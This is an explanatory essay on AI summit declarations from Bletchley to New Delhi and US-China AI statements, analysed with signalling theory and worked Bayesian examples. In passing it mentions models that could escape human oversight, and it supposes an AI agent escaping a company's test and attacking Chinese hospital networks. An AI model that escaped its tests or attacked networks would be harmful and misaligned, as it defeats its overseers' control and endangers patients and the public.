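# Cheap talk and costly signals in AI summit declarations and commitments

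## The AI summit statements and the problem of believing them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At each summit a group of governments issued a joint statement, and in Seoul a group of AI companies also made their own commitments. The statements are voluntary, and a government that signs one and then ignores it faces no fine or sanction under its terms.

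Other governments, companies and voters therefore have to judge for themselves how far to trust a signature. They can do so using signalling theory, a branch of game theory about how someone can make their intentions believable when others cannot see them.

### What the signers wrote

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "resolve", the firmest verb in any of the summit statements, four times, each time for a promise to talk or study together. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the European Union. They "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner" towards safe AI, to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI (the summits' name for the most capable general-purpose models), to support a network of scientific research, and to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue".

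The signers use softer verbs when they come closer to limiting the technology itself. Countries "should consider" an approach to regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". The signers "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and mitigate dangerous capabilities. On frontier risks they will "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they accept that national approaches may differ. They describe the danger much more bluntly, writing of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A week later, British ministers described the Declaration to Parliament in similarly modest terms. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they said it "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and they listed an agreement to test frontier models before and after release as a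 separate result of the meeting.

At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science, on 21 May 2024. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. China took part in person but signed neither. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) contains all the texts. The leaders "support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. They "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" and "note" the commitments that 16 companies had just made. In the annex they express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, list what those steps "may include", and state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

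The ministers came closest to making a promise that someone could later check. They "recognize our role" in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, but do not commit to setting them up. They then "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be severe unless reduced. Their examples of severe risk are a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that can escape human oversight. They give this work a date, but state only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

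In the press release that closed the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described the same passage in firmer terms, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". That wording would lead a reader to expect thresholds, when the Ministerial Statement gave reason to expect, at most, an attempt at proposals. The date passed in February 2025, and neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text contains any thresholds or any reference to the plan.

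The Paris text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The website of the Prime Minister of Canada carries it in full and lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Canada and China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Much of the statement describes what participants have already done, so those parts contain no promise that a signatory could later break. Participants "have identified priorities", founding members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI, and the participants "have discussed" AI and energy.

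When the Paris signers discuss future action, they mostly "recognize the need" for dialogue or "underline the need for a global reflection". They do reaffirm a "commitment to initiate" a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, but the UN General Assembly had already outlined both in its Global Digital Compact. On safety, they "commend" the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not use the word "frontier". A note at the top of Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A government could therefore sign it and still build any military system without contradicting its signature.

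*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has the softest wording of the summit declarations so far. The endorsing governments "take note of" seven initiatives and documents, including a charter on wider access to AI resources and a playbook on infrastructure. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "safety" and "frontier" do not appear. The passage on security only observes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The governments end by saying that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

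Over the four summits, the verbs weakened while the list of signers grew. The signers "resolve" to do something four times at Bletchley, once in the Seoul Ministerial Statement and never in Paris or New Delhi. This doesn't show that the softer wording drew the extra signers, because the guest list also grew, with participants from more than 100 countries coming to Paris.

### Signers, dates and penalties

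| Text | Signers | United States | China | Dated or measurable promise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Signers "look forward to" meeting again in 2024 | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | An "ambition" to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None |
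| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No date; restates a plan for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None | None |

Signatory counts can change after a summit because governments can join late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, and the British government added it to the published list only in February 2025. For Paris, the Canadian list has 60 signatories, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The New Delhi total rose within weeks or months. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries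 and two organisations at adoption, the Indian embassy's list has 89 entries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian public information site, gives 91. None of these differences affects the columns for the United States and China.

Governments have also kept writing statements between summits. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened government and company leaders to agree the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is separate from the Paris Statement of 2025 and more specific than anything in the table. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers undertook to report their systems' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up mechanisms for interrupting them. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in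 a shared public repository, and policymakers undertook to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

An outsider could check several of those promises, but the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that the Call lacks enforcement power.

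The next summit in the main series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities, using AI for prosperity and using it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit, responsible for overall coordination. The aim stated in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) is to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", with no mention of a binding agreement. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

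### Why a signature is hard to read

Suppose there are two kinds of government. A restrained government will limit risky AI work, for example by stopping the release of a model that its testers judge dangerous, even when a rival might gain from the delay, while a racing government will not. Game theorists call this a government's type. The government knows its own type, and everyone else has to guess. A signal is any statement or action by the government that may change their guess.

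Summit statements are hard to believe because restrained and racing governments both gain from seeming cautious. When rivals believe that a government is holding back, they have less reason to hurry their own programmes or cut short their safety tests. A restrained government wants this because it fears a race, while a racing government wants it because slower rivals are easier to beat. Both also want to calm voters who worry about AI and to be in the room when officials draft later rules. Signing a summit statement brings some of these benefits and takes only a minister's journey and some weeks of drafting. Since both kinds of government have a reason to sign, an observer cannot tell from the signature why a government signed.

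Theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and carries no penalty if it proves false. The summit statements come close to this. A costly signal is a statement or action whose cost makes it not worthwhile for a sender that lacks the quality being signalled. An expensive action reveals nothing if senders without that quality would take it just as readily. The Swiss Federal Council expects the main event in Geneva to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. A government racing to develop AI could pay that as easily as a restrained one, so the expense is little evidence of whether the host will limit its own AI work.

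A government that lets foreign inspectors into its largest AI data centres loses some secrecy whether it is restrained or racing, but if it is racing, it also risks exposing the work it wanted to hide. Racing governments would therefore have a stronger reason to refuse, so agreeing would give rivals some evidence that a government is restrained.

Theorists call the result pooling when both types send the same signal, so observers learn nothing from it about the sender, and separating when only one type sends it, so observers learn the sender's type. Most real cases probably lie in between, with some racing governments signing and others staying away.

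Rewards for signing can push a case towards pooling, where restrained and racing companies both sign. In November 2026 Macron told a UN summit in Barbados, by video, that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. If agreement alone opened the market, a racing company would gain as much from signing as a restrained one. More racing companies would sign, so each signature would reveal less about the company than it does now. If regulators instead tied access to conduct, such as passing an independent test, companies would have to do something that a racing company might find expensive.

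Dividing governments into two types simplifies a good deal. A government contains ministries that disagree, and it may not know how it will behave once a rival pulls ahead. Elections can also replace one type with another. The United States signed in 2023 and 2024, did not sign in Paris in 2025 after a change of president, and endorsed the New Delhi text in 2026. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit under one party and declined to sign in Paris under another. A signature can therefore reveal something only about the people in office at the time. Some leaders may also prefer to look bold rather than cautious, which would weaken the assumption that everyone wants to sign.

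### How far a signature should move a belief

The information lost under pooling can be put into numbers. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain government is restrained. Among 1,000 governments judged the same way, the observer would expect about 400 to be restrained and 600 to be racing.

Suppose first that every restrained government signs and that 90% of racing ones do too. Then 400 restrained governments and 540 racing ones sign. The chance that a signer is restrained is 400 out of 940, or about 43%, so a signature raises the observer's belief that a government is restrained by less than three percentage points.

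Now suppose that only 20% of racing governments sign, perhaps because signing falsely would hurt them. The signers are then 400 restrained governments and 120 racing ones, so about 77% of signers are restrained. An observer who initially thought a government was probably racing should now think it is probably restrained after seeing the same act. If half of the racing governments signed, 57% of signers would be restrained.

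The general rule is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the belief beforehand, r the share of restrained governments that sign and s the share of racing governments that sign, then:

belief after a signature = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of r to s. In the first case the ratio is 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1, and in the second it is 1 to 0.2, or 5. The observer's conclusion also depends on their initial belief. A suspicious observer who began at 10% would move to 11% in the first case and to about 36% in the second, and in both cases would still think the government was more likely racing than not. This is one reason rivals and allies can reasonably disagree about a government that signed the same statement.

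An observer has to estimate s by asking what a racing government would lose by signing and then carrying on as before. Judging by the wording of the summit statements alone, such a government would lose very little. The statements contain no penalties, and the single dated aim on risk thresholds lapsed without any consequence in later texts. An estimate near 90% therefore seems far more reasonable than one near 20%, unless something outside the texts increases that loss.

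Refusals to sign are also evidence. The example assumes that every restrained government signs, so a refusal would prove that a government is racing. That is too strong, because a restrained government might object to a clause on trade or sovereignty. Suppose that 5% of restrained governments refuse for such reasons. If 90% of racing governments sign, a refusal lowers the belief that a government is restrained from 40% to 25%. If 20% of them sign, it lowers that belief to 4%.

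A signature can also be evidence against restraint. If 30% of restrained governments refuse a statement because they think it too weak, while 90% of racing governments sign, a signature lowers an observer's belief that a government is restrained to about 34%. The observer needs some idea of why governments sign or refuse before drawing conclusions from either.

Repeated signatures probably add little evidence. Eight countries and the EU have signed all five texts in the table: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. If each signing were an independent test that 90% of racing governments passed, 59% of them would pass all five, and the observer's belief would rise from 40% to about 53%. But the tests are unlikely to be independent, because a racing government that found one painless statement worth signing will usually sign the next for the same reasons.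 If the same 90% of racing governments sign every time, the later signatures add nothing to the first, and the belief stays at 43%.

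## When a statement that costs nothing can still inform

A signature on a summit statement reveals little because governments racing to develop AI want to be seen as restrained, just as restrained governments do. A listener can believe cheap talk when the speaker shares enough of the listener's interests. Switching on a car's indicator takes almost no effort, but other drivers rely on it because hardly anyone gains by misleading them about a turn.

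An MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer gives the opposite case, a firm that asks applicants how good they are as employees. Every applicant will claim to be good, so the firm learns nothing. Governments discussing AI usually fall between the drivers and the applicants. They all want to avoid a catastrophe, but each would like the others to show a little more restraint than its own conduct warrants.

### Crawford and Sobel's model

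Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard model of these in-between cases. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not makes a statement that costs nothing and that the receiver cannot check. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

In the AI case, the sender is government A, which knows how far it will restrain its own risky work. This restraint is a number m from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as anyone could ask), so A's possible types form a scale instead of two groups. Government B cannot see m and at first thinks every value equally likely. After hearing A's statement, B chooses how far to reciprocate, y, on the same scale. To reciprocate, B slows its own work and also proposes joint tests, staff exchanges and visits, which make demands on A.

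B wants its reciprocity y to match A's restraint m exactly, so it loses (y − m)². A wants slightly more reciprocity than its restraint warrants and loses (y − m − b)², where b is A's bias. Because the losses are squared, a large miss is much worse than a small one. If b is 0.1 and A's restraint is 0.5, A wants B to reciprocate at 0.6.

Because of this bias, B cannot rely on exact statements from A. If B took numbers at face value, A would announce 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. B would learn to subtract 0.1, A would then announce 0.7, and so on without end.

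Two cruder statements do survive. Suppose A can only promise "little" or "much" restraint, and B takes "little" to mean anything below 0.3 and "much" anything above it. B does best by reciprocating at the middle of the range it has in mind, so it responds to "little" with 0.15 and to "much" with 0.65. A chooses whichever response is closer to what it wants:

| A's restraint | Reciprocity A wants | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | A's statement |
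|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | "Little" |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | "Little" |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "Much" |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | "Much" |

A government at 0.2 would like somewhat more than the 0.15 it gets for telling the truth. But if it exaggerates, it gets 0.65, which means more joint testing and more visitors than it wants, so it tells the truth.

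The split falls at 0.3 and a third statement won't fit because each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. At the boundary between two ranges, A must be indifferent between B's two responses, so the response A wants, which is b above the boundary, must lie halfway between them. If the lower range has length L and the upper one length U, the halfway point is (U − L) ÷ 4 above the boundary, so U − L = 4b. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale exactly. Three would need at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, more than the whole scale.

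If the bias b is 0.25, the upper range would have to be longer than the lower one by the full length of the scale, which leaves no room for a lower range. At that bias or any larger one, A's statements convey nothing. A smaller bias allows more distinct statements. Three are possible if b is below one twelfth, and seven if b is 0.01.

Two vague statements help both parties considerably. With no information, B would always reciprocate at 0.5, and its average loss would be about 0.083. With the two statements, B's average loss falls to 0.031, and A gains by the same amount. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's more general results, in which both parties, before the sender learns its own value, prefer the outcome with the largest number of distinct statements, and the receiver does better as their preferences converge.

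Even so, informative talk is not certain. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that if a game allows an outcome with N distinct statements, it also allows outcomes with any smaller number, down to one. In the one-statement outcome, B expects A's words to be noise and ignores them, so A has no reason to choose them carefully. Even two governments with plenty in common can get stuck in that outcome.

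Laboratory evidence mostly supports the model. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested it with volunteers playing for money and found that senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receivers'. Senders were still more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than the theory predicts. Volunteers playing for small sums may have less to lose from honesty than governments do.

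### Why vague wording can be the only believable wording

With a bias of 0.1, "little" covers the lowest 0.3 of the range and "much" covers the remaining 0.7. The more flattering claim is vaguer because more senders are tempted to make it. If A replaced "much" with an unbacked promise of exactly 0.8, B would have no reason to read it as anything more precise than "above 0.3". Diplomats who write "support" or "strive" may therefore be committing themselves as firmly as anyone would believe without a penalty or an inspection. Firmer verbs alone would not have made the summit texts more informative.

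The same reasoning limits what vague wording can achieve. In the model, B learns something because A chose between two statements. At a summit, every signer endorses the same text, so a vague declaration can inform observers only to the extent that some governments refuse to sign it. National statements in each government's own words would give observers more to compare, even if all of them were vague.

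The model also works only if A dislikes getting too much reciprocity. That is reasonable if B's cooperation comes with joint tests and visits, but much less so if B simply slows down. A racing government would want its rival to slow down as much as possible whatever its own plans, so it would always promise "much", and B would learn nothing from the promise. Whether cheap talk can work on a subject depends largely on whether a sender with bad intentions would still prefer the response it gets by being honest.

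### Farrell and Rabin's tests, and Aumann's objection

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), give two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to do what it said once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The listener has good reason to trust a statement that passes both tests and should ignore one that passes neither.

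The hard cases are self-committing without being self-signalling. Robert Aumann built the best-known example in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A defects | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players do best if both cooperate. Suppose A promises to cooperate and B believes it, so B cooperates too. A then gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing.

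But suppose A intends to defect, perhaps because it doubts that B will cooperate. A then gets 8 if B cooperates and 7 if B defects, so it still wants B to cooperate and will make the same promise. The promise is not self-signalling, since A wants B to believe it whether or not it is true. Aumann concluded that B learns nothing from it.

B also has a lot to lose if it trusts A and A defects. If q is the chance that A will cooperate, B expects 9q from cooperating and 7 + q from defecting, so it should cooperate only if q is above 7/8, or 87.5%. An observer who starts at 40%, as in the earlier example, would reach that level only if fewer than about one in ten racing governments would make the promise.

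Farrell replied that whether Aumann is right depends on when the speaker decides what to do. If A decides before choosing its words, Aumann is right, because A would say the same thing whether it planned to cooperate or defect. If A speaks first and decides afterwards, B can reason that A, expecting B to believe the promise, will find it best to keep it. Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still help in such a game.

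Experiments support both sides in part. Gary Charness, in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), let one player send a message about what they would do in games of this kind. When the sender spoke before choosing, the pairs mostly reached the cooperative outcome. When the sender chose first, messages helped much less, as one would expect from Farrell's reply. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), compared Aumann's game with one in which a player who plays safe gets the same payoff whatever the other chooses. Talk increased cooperation in both games, but less so in Aumann's.

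Governments that promise restraint on AI often resemble the sender who chose an action before sending a message. By the time a minister signs, laboratories have usually ordered their chips and planned their training runs. Aumann's pessimism therefore probably applies more to promises about existing programmes than to promises about undecided matters.

### Accidents, battlefields and the pace of development

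Since 2024, the United States and China have made statements to each other on several subjects, and their interests coincide far more on some than on others.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. If China believes the American half of this statement, it has less reason to fear a launch that no person ordered, and less reason to automate its own procedures in response. A machine's error could destroy the United States as well, so it would then want to keep its word, which makes the statement self-committing.

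The statement is less clearly self-signalling. A government that had secretly handed the decision to a machine would still prefer its rival to keep people in charge, so it would have some reason to lie. It would also have a reason to tell the truth, because an automatic retaliation system deters only enemies who know about it. But few governments want to give up this decision, and an observer who was already 95% sure that a rival kept people in control may learn almost nothing from the statement. It can still be useful, because each government now knows what the other expects of it and can raise the matter if something changes.

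The two governments added a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council used "AI" instead, but the versions otherwise nearly match, which suggests that officials settled the text together.

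The believability of talk over such a channel depends on the message. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and starts breaking into Chinese hospital networks, and Washington sends Beijing the IP addresses the agent is attacking from. If the warning is true, Washington gains from being believed, because the damage and the risk of retaliation both fall. It gains little from a false warning, which would waste Beijing's time and make Beijing more likely to dismiss the next one. Such a warning therefore passes both tests, and Beijing has reason to believe it.

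Suppose Washington adds that the attack was an accident. It would want Beijing to believe this even if it had ordered the attack, so the message is not self-signalling, and Beijing would be sensible to ask for evidence, such as the company's logs. The channel is therefore better suited to limiting damage than to settling blame, unless the two sides also agree on what proof to exchange.

The governments had already held a first AI dialogue in September, within their trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in an announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They promised another round in November. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected it to cover methods of testing advanced models before release and ways to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI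 cooperation and competition* (2026). Both sides then confirmed 27 November as the date, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Holding it on time would be a small test of the two governments' word, since anyone can check whether a meeting happened.

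Trump and Xi took up a harder issue when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account, as Centrum.cz describes it, mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained which operations would count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

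This promise covers far more than nuclear launch, and the two sides' interests overlap less. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A commander who gains from speed would like the enemy to keep slow human approval while quietly dropping it in their own forces. So the promise fails the self-signalling test, and it may also fail the self-committing test if a faster force would win against an enemy that kept its word.

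The two governments have hardly tried to reassure each other about the pace of AI development. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted regulation, and his administration tightened access to AI chips that week, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

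Even if the two leaders promised to slow down, the promise would have little credibility. Each side would want its rival to slow down whatever its own plans were, so the promise would not be self-signalling. If racing alone earned 10 in Aumann's table instead of 8, the promise would not be self-committing either, because A would do better by breaking it even if B believed it. Some officials may think a race is so dangerous that they would slow down if others did. That would bring the payoffs back to Aumann's version, where talk is weak but can still help.

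The US–China statements fit Crawford and Sobel's model fairly well. Nuclear launch, where the two sides' interests are closest, has the most definite text. The battlefield promise is vaguer and rests mainly on one side's account, and there is no mutual promise on pace. The pattern has other possible explanations. For example, nuclear launch is easier to define than "major" military action, and a different American president made the 2024 agreement.

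### A name for honesty, and declarations that lose value

These tests treat each statement as if the parties would never speak again, but governments do, and a lie today may hurt them later. Anne Sartori made this the basis of a theory of diplomacy in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). In her account, a government caught bluffing loses its reputation for honesty, and for some time afterwards its statements no longer help it settle disputes. Governments therefore often tell the truth even when a bluff might work, and sometimes concede a minor issue so that others will believe them on a major one.

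Sartori's best-known case is China's warning in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if American troops advanced north. The warning was true, but Washington discounted it. She attributes this partly to China's failure to carry out earlier threats over Taiwan.

A variation on Aumann's game shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose again that a lone defector earns 10. Lying then earns a side 1 more than the 9 it would get from mutual cooperation. If the liar is caught, nobody will believe it in later dealings. Both sides will then defect, and the liar will earn 7 each time instead of 9. Over five such dealings, it would lose 10. Lying is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 10%.

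That incentive disappears if the prize is large enough. If racing alone earned 25, a single lie would gain 16, which is more than the liar could lose over five later dealings, so it would lie even if it was certain to be caught. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to be decisive will care little about being believed afterwards. Sartori's argument therefore gives more reason to trust promises about incidents and testing than promises about the pace of development.

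Reputation can make cheap talk informative only if others can notice a lie. A government that promised to "strive to promote" safety research cannot easily break its word, so signing does not put its reputation at risk and behaving well does not improve it. The Seoul ministers should have lost some credibility when their aim on risk thresholds lapsed, but not much, since they had called it only an ambition.

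Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that repeated declarations reduce the value of all of them. He compares them to money, which buys less when a central bank issues more of it without a matching rise in output. When governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each one has less influence on what people expect and do. The first declaration on a subject may have a real effect and the second may even strengthen it, but by the tenth or twentieth the effect has shrunk sharply and may have turned negative. He adds that governments keep signing while changing little because they give up nothing by joining and would harm their reputations by refusing.

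In Floridi's version of the crying wolf story, unlike Aesop's, the wolf is real each time. People stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the alarm. His claim is compatible with Sartori's, since a government can lose its reputation by lying and a series of declarations can lose its value even if nobody lies. The two accounts differ over how far the damage spreads. If reputations belong to individual governments, an honest one can still be believed at the next summit. If observers discount every declaration because they can't tell serious ones from empty ones, they will discount the honest government's declarations too.

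Floridi distinguishes soft law (non-binding rules and principles) that leads towards binding law from soft law that replaces it. He looks for four features in a text: a review or expiry clause, a timetable for a binding instrument, duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He counts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts as substitutes for binding law. He judges the OECD's AI principles more favourably because they belong to an existing system of peer review and lawmakers drew on them for the EU's AI Act.

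Floridi's evidence for falling credibility is mostly indirect. He cites research on repeated warnings in other fields, such as tornado alerts, and the technology industry's 15 years of self-regulation before binding European laws. He does not measure whether officials or rivals believed the New Delhi text less than the Bletchley one. If informed observers already gave Bletchley little weight, later texts had little credibility to lose. He also accepts that the public may instead see all the activity as a sign that somebody is in control.

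He says he would be proved wrong if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. European data protection law followed decades of non-binding texts, but he attributes this to conditions that are mostly missing for AI worldwide, including a dominant regulator and a well-defined subject. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a mixed case by his four features, with duties for developers and some reporting but no timetable. Sartori's mechanism could also apply more to its promises than to those in the earlier declarations, because a developer that hides a known risk can later be caught.

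## How a cost makes a promise believable

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a firm that learns nothing by asking applicants how good they are can look at their education instead. Spence assumes that education makes nobody more productive. In his model, able applicants still get more of it because studying takes them less time and effort, so the firm can use education to identify them.

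Suppose a diploma raises an applicant's lifetime pay by $50,000. Earning it costs an able applicant $30,000 in fees and effort, and a less able one $70,000. The able applicant gains $20,000 by earning it, while the less able one would lose $20,000 and so doesn't try. The firm can therefore take a diploma as proof of ability.

Spence's condition for a signal that separates the types has two halves:

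- A sender of the wrong type must lose more by sending the signal than it gains from being believed.
- A sender of the right type must lose less by sending it than it gains from being believed.

A signal only has to cost enough to deter imitators. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) presents a formal model with two kinds of signal. In that model, the least costly way to separate the types leaves the low type exactly indifferent between copying the high type and sending nothing. Costlier separating signals fail D1, a standard test of what an observer can reasonably infer from an unexpected signal. In the diploma example, the diploma only needs to cost the less able slightly more than $50,000.

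### Why a payment may not be enough

A government judging a rival's promise of restraint on AI is in the same position as the firm. Suppose being believed is worth 4 units to a restrained government and 6 to a racing one. The racing government gains more because it would use a rival's delay to pull ahead.

Suppose a government can back its promise by paying a sum it never gets back. If the sum is 3, both a racing government and a restrained one gain by paying, so the rival learns nothing. If it is 7, neither pays. If it is 5, only a racing government would gain by paying, so the rival should take payment as evidence of racing. Once everyone understood this, nobody would pay. No sum works, because it would have to be above 6 to deter the racing government and below 4 to be worth paying for the restrained one.

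If the two values were reversed, with 6 for the restrained government and 4 for the racing one, a payment of 5 would separate them. Threats over territory often fit this pattern, because a state that would really fight for land usually values keeping it more than a bluffing state does, and will pay more to be believed. Promises of restraint are harder to back with money, because the sender that intends to cheat may have the most to gain.

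The payment also fails because it costs both types the same. A six-month pause in its largest training runs, by contrast, might cost a restrained government 3, since it was in no great hurry, and a racing government 8, since it would lose a lead it meant to use. That pause would separate the types, as Spence's diploma does.

### A penalty for breaking the promise

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat or commitment believable. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, and lose that money whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie their own hands by creating a cost they will bear later only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's main example of tied hands is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers, chiefly among voters at home, for going back on a public threat or promise.

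In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they face no penalty if they keep their word. But tying their hands also makes war more likely. The equivalent danger for AI is that a government bound to hold back may struggle to respond when a rival races ahead. Fearon noted that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model does not explain.

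The AI example shows the advantage of tied hands. Suppose a government that breaks its promise incurs a penalty P if the breach is detected, and the chance of detection is q. A restrained government keeps its word, so it gains 4 and incurs no penalty. A racing government that signs and cheats faces an expected penalty of q × P, which must be more than 6 to deter it.

If inspectors detect one breach in five, q is 0.2 and P must be above 30, five times what the racing government stands to gain. If they detect half of all breaches, a penalty above 12 is enough. If they detect only one in twenty, it must be above 120. These figures assume that every detected breach is punished, but what matters is the chance that a breach is both detected and punished. If inspectors detect one breach in five and governments punish only half of those, P must be above 60. If P is zero, as it is under the terms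 of every summit declaration so far, better detection alone makes no difference.

Racing governments will not all gain exactly 6 from being believed. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between 2 and 10, q is 0.2, and every restrained government signs. Each racing government signs if it gains more than it expects to pay. The last column shows how far a signature should move an observer who began with a 40% belief that the government was restrained:

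| Penalty P | Expected penalty, q × P | Racing governments that sign | Belief after a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 14 | 2.8 | 90% | 43% |
| 30 | 6 | 50% | 57% |
| 42 | 8.4 | 20% | 77% |
| 50 | 10 | 0% | 100% |

A small penalty is therefore very weak evidence. The first 14 units of penalty raise the observer's belief by three percentage points, and the next 28 raise it by 34.

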